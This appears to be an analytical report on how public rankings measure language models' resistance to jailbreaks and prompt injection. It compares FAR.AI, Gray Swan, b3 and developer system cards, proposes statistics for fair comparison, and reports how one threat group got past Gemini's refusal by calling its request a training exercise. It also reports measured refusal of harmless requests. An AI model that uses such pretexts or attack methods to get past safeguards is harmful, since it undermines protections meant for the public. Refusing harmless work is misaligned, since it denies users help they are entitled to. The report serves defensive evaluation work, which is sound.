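
Frequent refusal doesn't guarantee robustness. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests, and these rates had almost no correlation with the share of harmful requests the models answered (r = −0.032). Airavata had the highest refusal rate on harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but enough to show that testers can't infer one rate from the other.

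Youden's J combines the two by subtracting the share of harmless requests a model refuses from the share of harmful ones it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on 141 biology prompts. Each group of three prompts described similar tasks at different levels of risk, from harmless to dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate research and harm. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests, which suggests that it had mainly become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

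## What do the public robustness rankings measure?

0DIN, which tests models against exploits that security researchers have validated, ranks GPT-5.4 as the riskiest of 26 models. The exploits succeeded against it in 492 of 1,385 attempts (36%). But when Conley and Chang tested the same model for Cisco, their single-message attacks succeeded only 2.7% of the time.

Both figures can be right, because the attacks were different. An exploit has to work on some model before anyone can validate it, so 0DIN's list may also be biased against the models that researchers attack most. The number of probes also varied by model, with 1,385 for GPT-5.4 and 1,683 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

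The table below compares four public tests. Timm and colleagues ran the first for FAR.AI. The second and third are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from attack contests and from benchmarks that reuse the contestants' attacks. Bazinska and colleagues built the fourth, a benchmark called b3.

| Test | Where the attacks came from | Adapted to each model? | Effort spent on each model | Who runs it |
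|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Public techniques, combined at random or by one expert | No | 1,500 attacks, with more runs for those that pass a first screen | A research nonprofit |
| Gray Swan's contests | People attacking the ranked models | Yes | As much as contestants choose to spend | A security company |
| Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | Its contests | Apparently not | Scored on a single attempt | The same company |
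| b3 | People attacking seven models | No | 210 attacks, 3,150 scored responses | A security company, with academic and government partners |

### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks four flagship models by how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

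Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the other 44 add something to it, change its form or follow up on the answer. The researchers rewrote the techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

An attacker could combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed there too, on all 72 in the domain.

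| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

The expert's choices raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. They also narrowed the relative gap between the models, from 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini in the random pool to 1.7 times as many in the expert pool. All these counts are probably too low, because the judge missed about a quarter of real jailbreaks, so a combination had to work on nearly every request to reach a measured success rate of 75%.

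Many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered even where the sample contained none. If 0.3% of the 100 million random combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, there would be 300,000 jailbreaks, but a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

Some of Grok's weakness appears even without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent 180 technical requests ten times each with no attack, Grok answered 15 of them at least once. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

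The leaderboard also ranks whole systems, including any filters the companies put around their models. Anthropic's interface rejected every plain harmful request to Claude Fable 5 before the model began to answer. All four companies' interfaces rejected at least 80% of biological requests, and random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four. Filters of this kind can't explain every such result, because OpenAI's interface rejected under 3% of plain chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers found no universal chemical jailbreak for that model either.

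### The attacks FAR.AI left out

Timm and colleagues excluded every method that searches against a live target, including GCG, because running a separate search for each combination of model, attack and request would have required too many resources. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress.

Grok and Gemini have already failed, and stronger attacks could only make them look worse. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the missing adaptive attacks are the ones most likely to succeed, so an adaptive test might separate the two models or bring one of them closer to Gemini. Franco's adaptive tree search, for example, got harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 on about 5% of requests, which is well above zero but far short of a universal jailbreak.

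The expert pool may also have a source bias. The red-teamer chose techniques from experience, which must have come from attacking particular models. Timm and colleagues don't name those models, though they say nobody optimised the pool for any one model or domain. In the injection competition, attacks built on weak models often failed on strong ones. If the red-teamer had succeeded mostly against weaker models, the pool would be better at breaking models like Grok and Gemini than models like Claude Fable 5.

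The random pool provides a partial check, because nobody chose its combinations for their success, and the models rank in the same order on it. Timm and colleagues compared the two pools' success rates in each of the five domains on Grok and Gemini, and found a rank correlation of 0.93 across these ten cases. They conclude that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective but didn't find new weak points.

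That seems right for Grok and Gemini, but the correlation is not evidence about the other two models. Since both pools used the same 67 techniques, their results would agree even if the techniques favoured some models. Many of these techniques probably became well known because they worked on popular chatbots, so a model whose developer had studied the public attacks closely would do well against either pool.

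FAR.AI would mostly accept this description. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and suggests that governments could make the Minimal Standard FAR.AI published with it a condition of public contracts. The standard tests whether a developer has adopted defences that its competitors already use against readily available attacks, and public techniques are the right way to test that.

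### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI has two ways of calculating the cost of a jailbreak. For its headline figures, it divides the total spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The 63 jailbreaks for Grok at $58 each come to about $3,700, and the 18 for Gemini at $278 each come to about $5,000.

The second calculation imagines an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Survivors get a longer test of 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that a combination clears the 75% bar. The expected cost is

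c × (8 + 95s) × (V/W) × D

Here c is the price of one attempt and s is the average chance that a combination passes the first screen, so each combination takes 8 + 95s attempts on average. V is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to go through V/W combinations. D is at least 1 and rises when successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

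Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, 5% of combinations pass the screen, 20 out of 1,000 are expected to pass both tests, and D is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts on each of 50 combinations, which costs about $64, and the correction for near-copies raises this to $96. (For someone drawing at random from this same pool, near-copies don't make the first success any rarer. The correction is more useful as a guard against counting one weakness many times.)

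| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

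Grok's weakest domain differs between the two calculations. Cyber is its cheapest domain by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but it costs $206 by the second method, more than any other domain in which random search broke Grok. This may be because the cyber jailbreaks were more alike than the others or only barely succeeded, since the second method gives less weight to jailbreaks of either kind.

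The order of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first screen, the 75% threshold and several other settings, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, but the size of the gap changed. An attacker who skips the screen and gives every combination the long test would pay about $6,200 to break Gemini for cyber requests, less than half the lower bound for Claude Fable 5.

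That lower bound depends on how much testing the researchers did. When they found no universal jailbreak, W would be close to zero and the formula would give an infinite cost, so they set W to 3. If the true expected number of universal jailbreaks were 3, a test would find none about 5% of the time, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. A search twice as large that also found none would roughly double the bound for the same model. The published bound is also the same for all four models, even though the formula includes each model's price.

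The "over a hundredfold" difference between the models comes from comparing a measured price with the size of a failed search. The real gap could be much larger for an attacker using FAR.AI's method, or smaller for one who adapts. The announcement also overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that works in every domain. The full report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain, and random search found none for biology.

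### Gray Swan's contests and benchmarks

In Gray Swan's Arena, people compete for prizes by attacking anonymous models, and can adapt their attacks to each response. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched it in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money. In a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

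Because contestants attack the ranked models directly, this ranking avoids much of the source bias of a shared pool. But Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, so someone who breaks a model with the tenth message of a conversation adds one success and nine failures. If robust models take longer conversations to break, the success rate per message will exaggerate their lead compared with the rate per conversation. Only about a quarter of the contestants broke any model, so the results also depend on which models the more skilled contestants chose to attack.

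For its benchmarks, Gray Swan tests newly released models on attacks that came from the contests, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It has scored 54 models on attacks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. The table gives some of the newest results, from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical, chance of a break in one attempt | Biological, chance of a break in one attempt |
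|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A model released after a contest has an advantage against the contest's attacks, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the rerun of the injection competition. The advantage could be large, since Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of the attacks in an earlier Arena contest also worked on other models. The advantage matters less when comparing the three models above with one another, because all three are new.

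Gray Swan also has commercial interests in the field it measures. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon under "Trusted by" on its website, and it sells Cygnal, a filter trained on attacks that reliably work against leading models. In December 2026 the tracker added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently the company's own. If Gray Swan trains a defence on attacks from its contests, a benchmark built from those contests will overstate how robust that defence is, even if the individual attacks are different.

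There is no sign that these interests have changed the order of other companies' models, and the tracker has published an independence policy. The injection competition's organisers, Dziemian and colleagues, included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were ranked. But contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, which would make it hard to favour a company's model.

### The b3 benchmark

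Bazinska and colleagues controlled for players' effort more carefully than most organisers of public contests. They randomly assigned each of their 947 players to one of seven models, so nobody could concentrate on a model that seemed easy. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers used the 210 attacks that worked best across all seven models to rank 31 models.

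Those 210 attacks were much stronger than the rest. Their average score across the seven models was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the researchers released. The researchers withheld the strongest attacks, partly so that developers couldn't train on them.

Leaving out each model's results on attacks built against it made no difference to the ranking. This is good evidence against one kind of source bias, but the way attacks were selected could still have biased the ranking. Attacks were more likely to enter the pool if they worked well on the original seven models, but they weren't selected for working on the other 24. The three models ranked most secure, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Opus 4.1, were all outside the original seven. They may have been more secure anyway, since several of the seven were older models. Rerunning the selection with a different set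 of seven would help settle whether it affected the ranking.

The MLCommons benchmark avoids part of this problem by excluding its source models.

The b3 ranking also measures a different kind of security than FAR.AI's. Most of its attacks try to make an agent leak data, call the wrong tool or insert something into its output, and only one of the ten imaginary agents tests for harmful content. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning came 13th overall but first on that agent. The difference in what the rankings measure may partly explain why Grok 4 led b3 in October 2025 while Grok 4.5 came last on FAR.AI's leaderboard nine months later, although they are also different models.

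### Scores that combine several things

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how well a model judges requests more than how well it resists attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five components: four versions of existing public tests, and a fifth that checks whether a model keeps refusing under common adversarial techniques. The final score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

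This prevents a model from winning by refusing everything, but two models can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose refusals counted twice as much as answers. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 83.3. So would a model that refused 80% and answered 90%, although it complied with four times as many harmful requests. A developer could also raise a model's score by making it answer more harmless requests, without making it harder to attack.

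Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models itself without safety filters, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do. The index therefore ranks unfiltered open models alongside closed ones that may have filters. Its partners include Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, and industry partners helped decide which harms the index covers first.

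Other security companies publish rankings based on their own scores. Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, test models as agents against adaptive attackers and give each a risk score from 0 to 1,000. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 83, GPT-5 scored 221 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 316. These scores aren't attack success rates, so GPT-OSS 120B isn't necessarily four times as easy to break as GPT-5.6 Terra.

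F5's monthly leaderboard (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. FAR.AI had earlier ranked the same models first and last on a much shorter list. The two organisations chose their attacks separately, so their agreement is less likely to come from a quirk of one set of attacks, though both may have relied on the same well-known techniques.

### Developers' own figures

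Developers publish robustness figures in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The figures are hard to turn into a ranking because developers run different tests. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by mid-2026.

| Developer and models | Tests of prompt injection | Kinds of agent tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | A Gray Swan benchmark, the adaptive attack tool Shade and an internal test with 129 browser environments | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing |
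| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | An internal test with known attacks | Agents connected to outside services |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None published | None |
| Meta, Llama | The public benchmark AgentDojo | One kind |

A reader who compares only the numbers could easily penalise the company that tested most thoroughly, because known attacks usually succeed less often than adaptive ones, and a company that publishes nothing has no bad results for the reader to see.

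Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 says that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the card, also describes an adaptive test in coding environments with 200 attempts per scenario, where the attack success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The meaning of these two rates depends on whether they are shares of scenarios or of attempts. If they are shares of scenarios, attackers with 200 attempts almost always failed against both models. If they are shares of attempts, the simple formula for repeated attempts gives a success within 200 attempts in up to 56% of scenarios for the newer model and up to 99% for Opus 4.8. The newer model would then be about five times as robust per attempt, but less than twice as robust over the whole search.

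System cards do include unfavourable results. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the instructions Anthropic adds on its own website made such answers less frequent. A developer's figures are probably most useful for comparing its own models over time, provided it keeps the test the same.

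The rankings are least useful when the developer trained the model against the same attacker used in the test. Suppose an attacker model is good at finding one kind of weakness and poor at finding another. The developer trains the target to resist the attacks that succeeded, then runs the attacker again. The success rate falls because the target has learned to resist the kind of input this attacker tends to write, but the second weakness may be as bad as ever. Letting the attacker adapt during the test doesn't necessarily help, since it will mostly search where it searched before.

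R2D2 is the clearest example, since its training against GCG gave it little protection from a template with a different structure.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is an attacker trained by self-play, a method in which a model improves by competing against itself or an opponent that is also learning. It should stay effective longer than a fixed method such as GCG, because its training pushes it to find new weaknesses once the old ones stop working. It is still limited to attacks that it can discover and that its training rewards. If a company used such an attacker to train its own model and then to compare that model with a competitor's, only its own model would have been trained against the attacker used in the test.

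## How would a fair comparison be run?

In a fair comparison, testers search for attacks on each model separately, under the same rules and with the same budget. Testers who have only a fixed pool of attacks can correct for some of the source bias, but each correction depends on assumptions that they often can't check with the pool alone.

### Attacking each model directly

The tester starts by fixing the threat model and the goals. For example, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, assumes an attacker who knows an agent's design and defences, and can query it repeatedly and watch what it does. The attacker can change only the outside data the agent reads. Every model should face the same goals, since a model that gets easier ones will look weaker. In the injection competition, three models couldn't read images, so they faced only 29 of the 37 scenarios.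 A fair ranking that included them would use only those 29.

Next, the tester sets some goals aside for testing. Attackers can use the remaining development goals to choose methods and settings, but they don't see the test goals until those choices are final. A random split can put versions of the same task on both sides, so holding out whole scenarios is safer. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's paper on its automated attacker, reports holding out entire scenarios and whole classes of attack that had worked before.

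The tester then runs the same set of search methods on every model, with the same maximum budget. For instance, He and colleagues allowed about 250 attempts per task with each of two adaptive methods. The order of testing matters, because an attacker who has just broken model A may bring a useful idea to model B. One solution is to finish all the searches separately, then try every successful attack on every other model and count a goal as achieved if any attack works. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, combines attacks in this way.

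In the earlier example of models A and B, direct attacks achieved 40 of 100 goals on A and 60 on B. Fifteen of the attacks built on B also worked on A, so sharing the attacks could raise A's total to 55 at most, still below B's 60. Sharing removes much of the source bias because each model is tested with the attacks built on it and those built on the other models. However, a model with a close relative in the comparison is in effect searched for weaknesses twice.

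The tester should also rerun each successful attack several times. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts that each have a 1% chance of working, about ten will succeed, and they will look perfectly reliable until someone repeats them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 150 small models, avoided this by choosing a model's most effective prompts on half of its responses and scoring them on the other half. An attacker who needs only one success may not care about reliability, so it makes sense to report both the original successes and the success rate on reruns.

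A few reruns are usually enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the uncertainty in an average score into two parts, which come from the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, taking four answers to each question instead of one halves the variance, but taking even more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds in total. Beyond a few reruns, the tester gains more by adding goals.

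The tester should then check the judge on a sample of each model's responses. Two members of Chang's team labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one, and settled their disagreements before looking at the judge's verdicts. A random sample from a very robust model may contain no successful attacks, so the sample should include extra responses that the judge flagged as harmful. The tester has to correct for this oversampling when estimating the judge's error rates.

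Finally, the tester publishes the success rate at every budget up to the maximum, as a curve with confidence intervals. If every model had the same goals, the interval for the difference between two models should use the paired results. Suppose the direct test of A and B turned out like this:

| | Achieved on B | Not achieved on B |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved on A | 36 goals | 4 goals |
| Not achieved on A | 24 goals | 36 goals |

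The difference in success rates is 20 percentage points. If the tester treats the two rates as unrelated, the 95% interval runs from 6 to 34 points. To use the pairing, the tester scores each goal as 1 if only B failed to resist, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise, then calculates the interval from those scores. This interval is narrower, from 10 to 30 points, because mostly the same goals are easy against both models.

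### Correcting a fixed pool

Suppose the tester can't run new searches and has only the 100 successful attacks from the example, 40 built on A and 60 built on B. The combined pool succeeds 51% of the time on A and 66% on B. The table compares these rates with the results of two simple corrections. In the last two columns, B's attacks succeed on A 35% of the time instead of 25%. Only that rate changes, so B is still weaker in the direct test.

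| Method | A | B | A, changed example | B, changed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined pool | 51% | 66% | 57% | 66% |
| Equal weight for each source model | 57.5% | 60% | 62.5% | 60% |
| Without each target's own attacks | 25% | 30% | 35% | 30% |

Both corrections get the order right in the original example, though they shrink the gap from 15 points to 5 or less. In the changed example, both get the order wrong.

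They go wrong because they leave out useful evidence. The attacker put the same effort into both models and found 60 working attacks on B but only 40 on A, which is a good reason to think B is weaker. The combined pool keeps some of that information in its mix of attacks, but this helps only if the effort was equal and the tester kept every success, and neither was true in the injection competition.

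Giving each source model equal weight stops the one with the most attacks from dominating the pool, but it can increase the bias from including attacks tuned against the model being tested. In the competition's rerun, Dziemian and colleagues measured a 2.5% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5. With equal weights for all 13 source models, the rate would be at least 4.8%, because Opus's own 44 attacks would count for a thirteenth of the total instead of under 2%. Equal weighting also assumes that the list of source models is balanced. If five of them are versions of one model, that family gets five times the weight of a model with only one version on the list.

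Excluding the attacks built on each target removes the most direct bias, but the models then face different attacks. With only two models, each is tested on attacks built on the other, so the result depends on the strength of those attacks as well as the robustness of the targets. In the competition, the attacks built on Opus transferred best, and this correction would exclude them for Opus but keep them for every other model. With three or more models, it is better to compare each pair using only attacks built on the remaining models. Both models then face the same attacks, though one may still be more closely related to the models used to build them.

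A tester who publishes the full transfer matrix, with the number of attacks in each row, lets readers try all of these corrections. They can also fit a statistical model to it, such as

logit(p) = s + w + k

Here p is the success rate of one source's attacks on one target, s is the strength of the source's attacks, w is the target's weakness and k is their kinship, the extra success that comes from the two models being related. The simplest version uses one value of k when the source and target are the same model and zero otherwise. With two models, the difference in weakness is then

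w_B − w_A = ½ × [logit(B's attacks on B) − logit(A's attacks on A) + logit(A's attacks on B) − logit(B's attacks on A)]

The first two terms cancel in the example because both rates are 90%. The remaining terms give ½ × (−0.85 + 1.10), or about 0.13, so the odds of success are about 13% higher on B than on A. In the direct test, they were 125% higher. In the changed example, the result is −0.11, which again puts the models in the wrong order.

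With two models, the formula has as many unknowns as there are success rates, so it fits perfectly even if its assumptions are false. A matrix of 13 models gives 169 rates for only 26 unknowns, so the tester can check the fit. Without k, the formula is close to the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to jailbreak results from 50 models at a time and used it to predict success rates for other models.

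The formula also assumes that stronger attacks raise the odds by the same factor on every unrelated target. The competition's matrix doesn't seem to fit this assumption. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were at least 50 times higher for attacks built on Opus than for those built on Qwen. On the weaker models, they were at most about 14 times higher. This might be because the two Claude models are related, or because breaking a strong model takes a different kind of attack. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem when it fitted a statistical model of this type to jailbreak results. An advantage that held overall shrank or reversed on some models, including Claude 3.5.

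Success rates of exactly zero are also a problem, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. One kind of attack in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) never worked on Claude, so the paper treats the resulting estimate as descriptive only.

### How much kinship to allow for

To set k for related models as well as identical ones, a tester has to decide what counts as related. Chang and colleagues tested this with 25 sets of training data. For each set, they took three models that an earlier project had pretrained with different random seeds, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and how well those rates correlated between models.

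| What the two models shared | Correlation | Average success of one model's strongest prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 99% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% |

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, but sharing only the data added little overlap. This suggests that k should be substantial when one model derives from another, but not just because the same company trained both. The models had a billion parameters or fewer, and all the pairs in the table had the same type of safety training, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

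The last column also shows that selecting ready-made prompts on one model caused only a small source bias, but that is an average over hundreds of prompts. Of 91 attack templates, the best one for one model was also the best for a model from a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. A tester who relies on one template therefore needs to search for the best one again after a developer retrains a model.

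### Many copies of one attack

Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a report for Help Net Security, that thousands of successful attacks may be a few attacks repeated. In the underlying study, He and colleagues ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model to resist the PISmith attacks and another to resist the RL-Hammer attacks, and tested both copies with three other attacks. The most successful of these broke the copy trained on the larger PISmith collection on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on the RL-Hammer collection on 11.

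A difference of eight tasks could be chance. The researchers repeated the comparison with another model and another training method, and got differences of only one or two tasks, one of them in the opposite direction. Their analysis of the attacks is better evidence. A language model described the strategy behind each successful attack, ignoring details such as names and account numbers. The researchers then measured how well the strategies found so far could explain a separate set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine stages. A version they rewarded for finding new strategies reached about 0.6. The score depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as a new strategy, but it is more informative than counting differently worded attacks.

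The same problem can affect a pool used for ranking. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, and later found four groups of nearly identical attacks (98 attacks in total), each group from a single contestant.

Near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks. If a pool has n attacks in families of m, and the results within a family have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

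n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to model A's 51% on the combined pool.

| How the 100 attacks are related | Effective sample size | 95% interval for A |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 100 | 41% to 61% |
| 20 families of five, ρ = 0.5 | 33 | 34% to 68% |
| 20 families of five, ρ = 1 | 20 | 29% to 73% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same attack twice on an unprotected model, and the results of the two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Real families vary in size, so Miller gives a more general formula that adds up how much the results within each family rise or fall together. On one reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one.

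Source bias also makes the difference between two models more uncertain. Pairing the results by attack usually narrows the interval, but here it widens the interval because attacks built on A tend to work on A and fail on B, and attacks built on B do the reverse. If the 100 attacks are a random sample and the results are otherwise unrelated, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of 16 points, compared with 14 if the tester ignored the pairing. With 20 families and ρ = 0.5, the margin is about 28 points, so the pool can't show which model is weaker.

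Near-copies of an attack are sometimes worth keeping. The competition's 63 near-copies of one attack worked in many scenarios, and a real attacker would value an attack that general. The tester can keep all 63 in the average but treat them as one family when calculating the interval. Attacks can also be related by goal or author, so a cautious tester would try each grouping and report the widest interval.

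### When no attack succeeds

If none of n attacks succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate p is below about 3/n. If p were 3/n, the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, would be about 5%. This is called the rule of three. For example, if 100 attempts all fail, the tester can rule out rates above about 3% at that confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died.

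The n in the formula is the number of independent attempts. If 100 failed attacks come from 20 families whose members always fail together, n is 20 and the limit is about 15%, not 3%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare options can give incoherent results. Suppose one model resists all 100 attacks and another resists 99. A tester who used the 3% upper limit for the first and the observed 1% rate for the second would wrongly rank the second as more robust. Comparing the upper limits for both, about 3% and 4.7%, gives the right order. Two models that resist every attack can also have different limits just because one faced more attacks.

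More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. None of the 276 attacks built on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so the rule puts the success rate of such attacks below about 1.1%. Yet the attacks built on Opus worked on it at least half the time. Similarly, *PISmith* (2026), which introduced the automated attacker, reports that every static attack failed on GPT-5-nano, while its own attacker reached a 95% success rate. Adding more static attacks of the same kind would not have revealed that weakness.

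### Cost, access and secrecy

Adaptive tests are expensive. At 250 attempts per task, 40 tasks require up to 10,000 attempts for each model and method, which helps explain why He and colleagues used so few tasks. For *Render Before Reading*, seven experts worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked on at least one model, so each success cost about $52. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its automated system generated successful attacks on an agent for no more than $0.10 each. These costs aren't directly comparable, because the targets were different and the cheap attacks may include many near-copies.

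Testers can save money by estimating part of the curve. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of Beta distributions to model how success rates vary across tasks. With five trials per task, its estimates stayed close to results from 80 trials. The method works for repeated runs of a fixed system, but it can't predict what an attacker would discover by changing strategy. A sensible compromise is to screen every model with a fixed pool of attacks and save the expensive searches for models that are close in the ranking or that no attack has broken.

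Closed models limit what outsiders can test. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off the filters that some of them normally apply, but an independent tester may not get that cooperation. Methods that need output probabilities or gradients may be available for one company's model but not another's. The tester could publish two results. One would use only methods that every interface allows, which treats the models more equally. The other would use all the access available for each model, which is closer to what an attacker could do.

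Publishing the attacks lets other researchers check a ranking, but it also makes the attacks unsuitable for the next ranking. Dziemian and colleagues instead offered to run their full set on other models on request. Testers could also publish the result of every attack on every model, labelled by source, goal and family, but without the attack text. Readers could then recalculate the success rates and intervals, though they would still have to trust the tester about what the attacks were and whether they worked.

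### What every ranking should disclose

- The threat model, the goals, and which goals the tester used for development.
- The exact version and settings of each model, including any filters.
- The number of attacks built or selected on each source model, and which ranked models are related to those sources.
- The search methods and the budget for each model, including work done before the test.
- The rule for counting successes, and the success rate at several budgets.
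- The judge's error rates on each model.
- The number of distinct attack families, with confidence intervals that allow for them.
- The share of harmless requests that each model refuses.
- Who funded the test, and which developers had access to the attacks.

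## What does a ranking from non-adaptive attacks tell someone deploying a model?

A ranking from non-adaptive attacks is a good guide for someone deploying a model if most attackers reuse known attacks, but a poor one if many adapt their attacks to the model.

One view is that most attackers copy a jailbreak from a website and give up when it fails, or put the same injected instructions on hundreds of web pages. A static test measures the risk from these attackers directly, and a model that does badly on it lacks basic defences.

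Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, takes the opposite view. He calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one that works and will search for it. The attacker can then share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

The two views are compatible, since someone had to invent every jailbreak that others now copy. They differ on how common adapted attacks are.

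### What real attackers do

The best evidence that attackers reuse existing jailbreaks comes from companies that monitor their own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined how government-backed groups had used Gemini and found only a handful of jailbreak attempts. The attackers pasted public prompts and added a request for something like ransomware. None of the attempts got past Gemini's safeguards. One group tried a second public prompt, failed again and abandoned the session.

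Later that year, some attackers were adjusting their requests. The November issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini for help exploiting a compromised system and was refused. The group then presented the request as part of a training exercise, got an answer, and used the same pretext for later requests. This was technically an adaptive attack, but it took only one change of wording, and the pretext might have worked just as well on other models. The tracker's May issue (2026) still describes simple pretexts and reports no breakthrough against the core security of leading models.

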